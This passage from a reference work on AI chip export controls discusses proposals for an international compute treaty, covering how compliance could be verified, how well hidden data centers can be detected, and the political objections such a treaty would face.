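AI chips most resemble supercomputers in that buyers can substitute other hardware. Gaming cards have exceeded the 3A090 limits, and buyers can combine weaker chips. But combining them now takes many more chips. In 2000, about 20 ordinary processors together could exceed the export limit. Measured by TPP, matching the 29,000 H200s in the training example at the start of this reference would take more than 190,000 H20s, and a buyer would struggle to order that many unnoticed.

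Agreement among allies on chip controls is closer to what it was in the Wassenaar years than under CoCom, as Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act shows. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block its decisions. The United States partly makes up for the lack of agreement with the foreign direct product rule.

Chip controls are weakest on inspection rights. BIS cannot enter a Chinese data center without permission, just as it could not visit China's supercomputers before 1998. No treaty gives anyone the right to look for undeclared chips.

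### Proposals for an international agreement

Some researchers want to fill that gap with a treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues model their "Compute Pause Button" partly on nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would combine limits on chip production, a worldwide registry and technical restrictions on large training runs. They also cite Wassenaar, a much weaker model because its members can ignore one another's decisions.

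Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They consider three things that a treaty might require:

- **Declaring where AI chips are.** Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. They would also follow new chips from the factory. This could begin with existing technology.
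- **Staying below a limit on training.** Inspectors would rerun a sample of each data center's recorded work, much as Shavit proposed, and the operator would have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run.
- **Giving honest test results.** Inspectors would confirm that the model a country submits for safety tests is the one it actually uses, without seeing its weights.

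Most of the methods in the report still needed years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access could often substitute for missing technology. They also suggest that a treaty may be unnecessary if export controls and tight security keep the United States far enough ahead, since it could then regulate frontier development at home. If a treaty is needed, export controls could make it simpler by concentrating chips in fewer countries.

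Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test inspection methods before a treaty depends on them. That makes sense for the technology, but the politics of a treaty would be much harder. A buyer in Malaysia accepts inspections to get American chips, while a treaty would require the United States to open its own data centers to foreign inspectors.

### Objections to a chip treaty

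Iraq's programme suggests that the hardest task is finding what a country does not declare. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the proposed measures concern known data centers, with less attention to hidden ones. Satellites can reliably spot a site that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier found every data center above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s can fit in an ordinary-looking shipping container.

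Whether this matters depends on the treaty's limit. Four of the eight proposals cap training runs. One sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. A country that broke the cap with a secret year-long run at 40 percent utilization would need the following number of chips.

| Cap (operations) | H100s needed | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
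| 10²⁴ | about 80 | No |
| 10²⁵ | about 800 | Probably not |
| 10²⁷ | about 80,000 | Probably, unless the country hides it well |

A cap of 10²⁷ would be fairly easy to police today. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall to 10²⁵ within two years to give the same protection. A treaty could therefore become unenforceable soon after it took effect, unless inspectors had accounted for nearly every chip by then.

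Accounting for the chips already sold would be a large job. Epoch AI has traced all but 4.5 million of the world's frontier chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace all but around a million of those. South Africa is an encouraging precedent. After it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA used old production records to check whether it had declared all its enriched uranium. Inspectors could compare TSMC's and Nvidia's records with national declarations in the same way. However, South Africa had already dismantled its bombs and wanted to convince the inspectors.

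Countries would also need a reason to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power. A chip treaty could offer China access to advanced chips in inspected data centers. The United States would then give up part of the advantage that its export controls are meant to protect, and China would have to trust that Washington would not cut off the supply in the next trade dispute.

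Finally, detecting a violation does not end it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find one. In North Korea, more than a decade passed between a suspicious plutonium sample and a nuclear test, and other governments still failed to prevent the test. A country with enough hidden chips could finish a training run in a few months, which would leave other governments much less time to respond.
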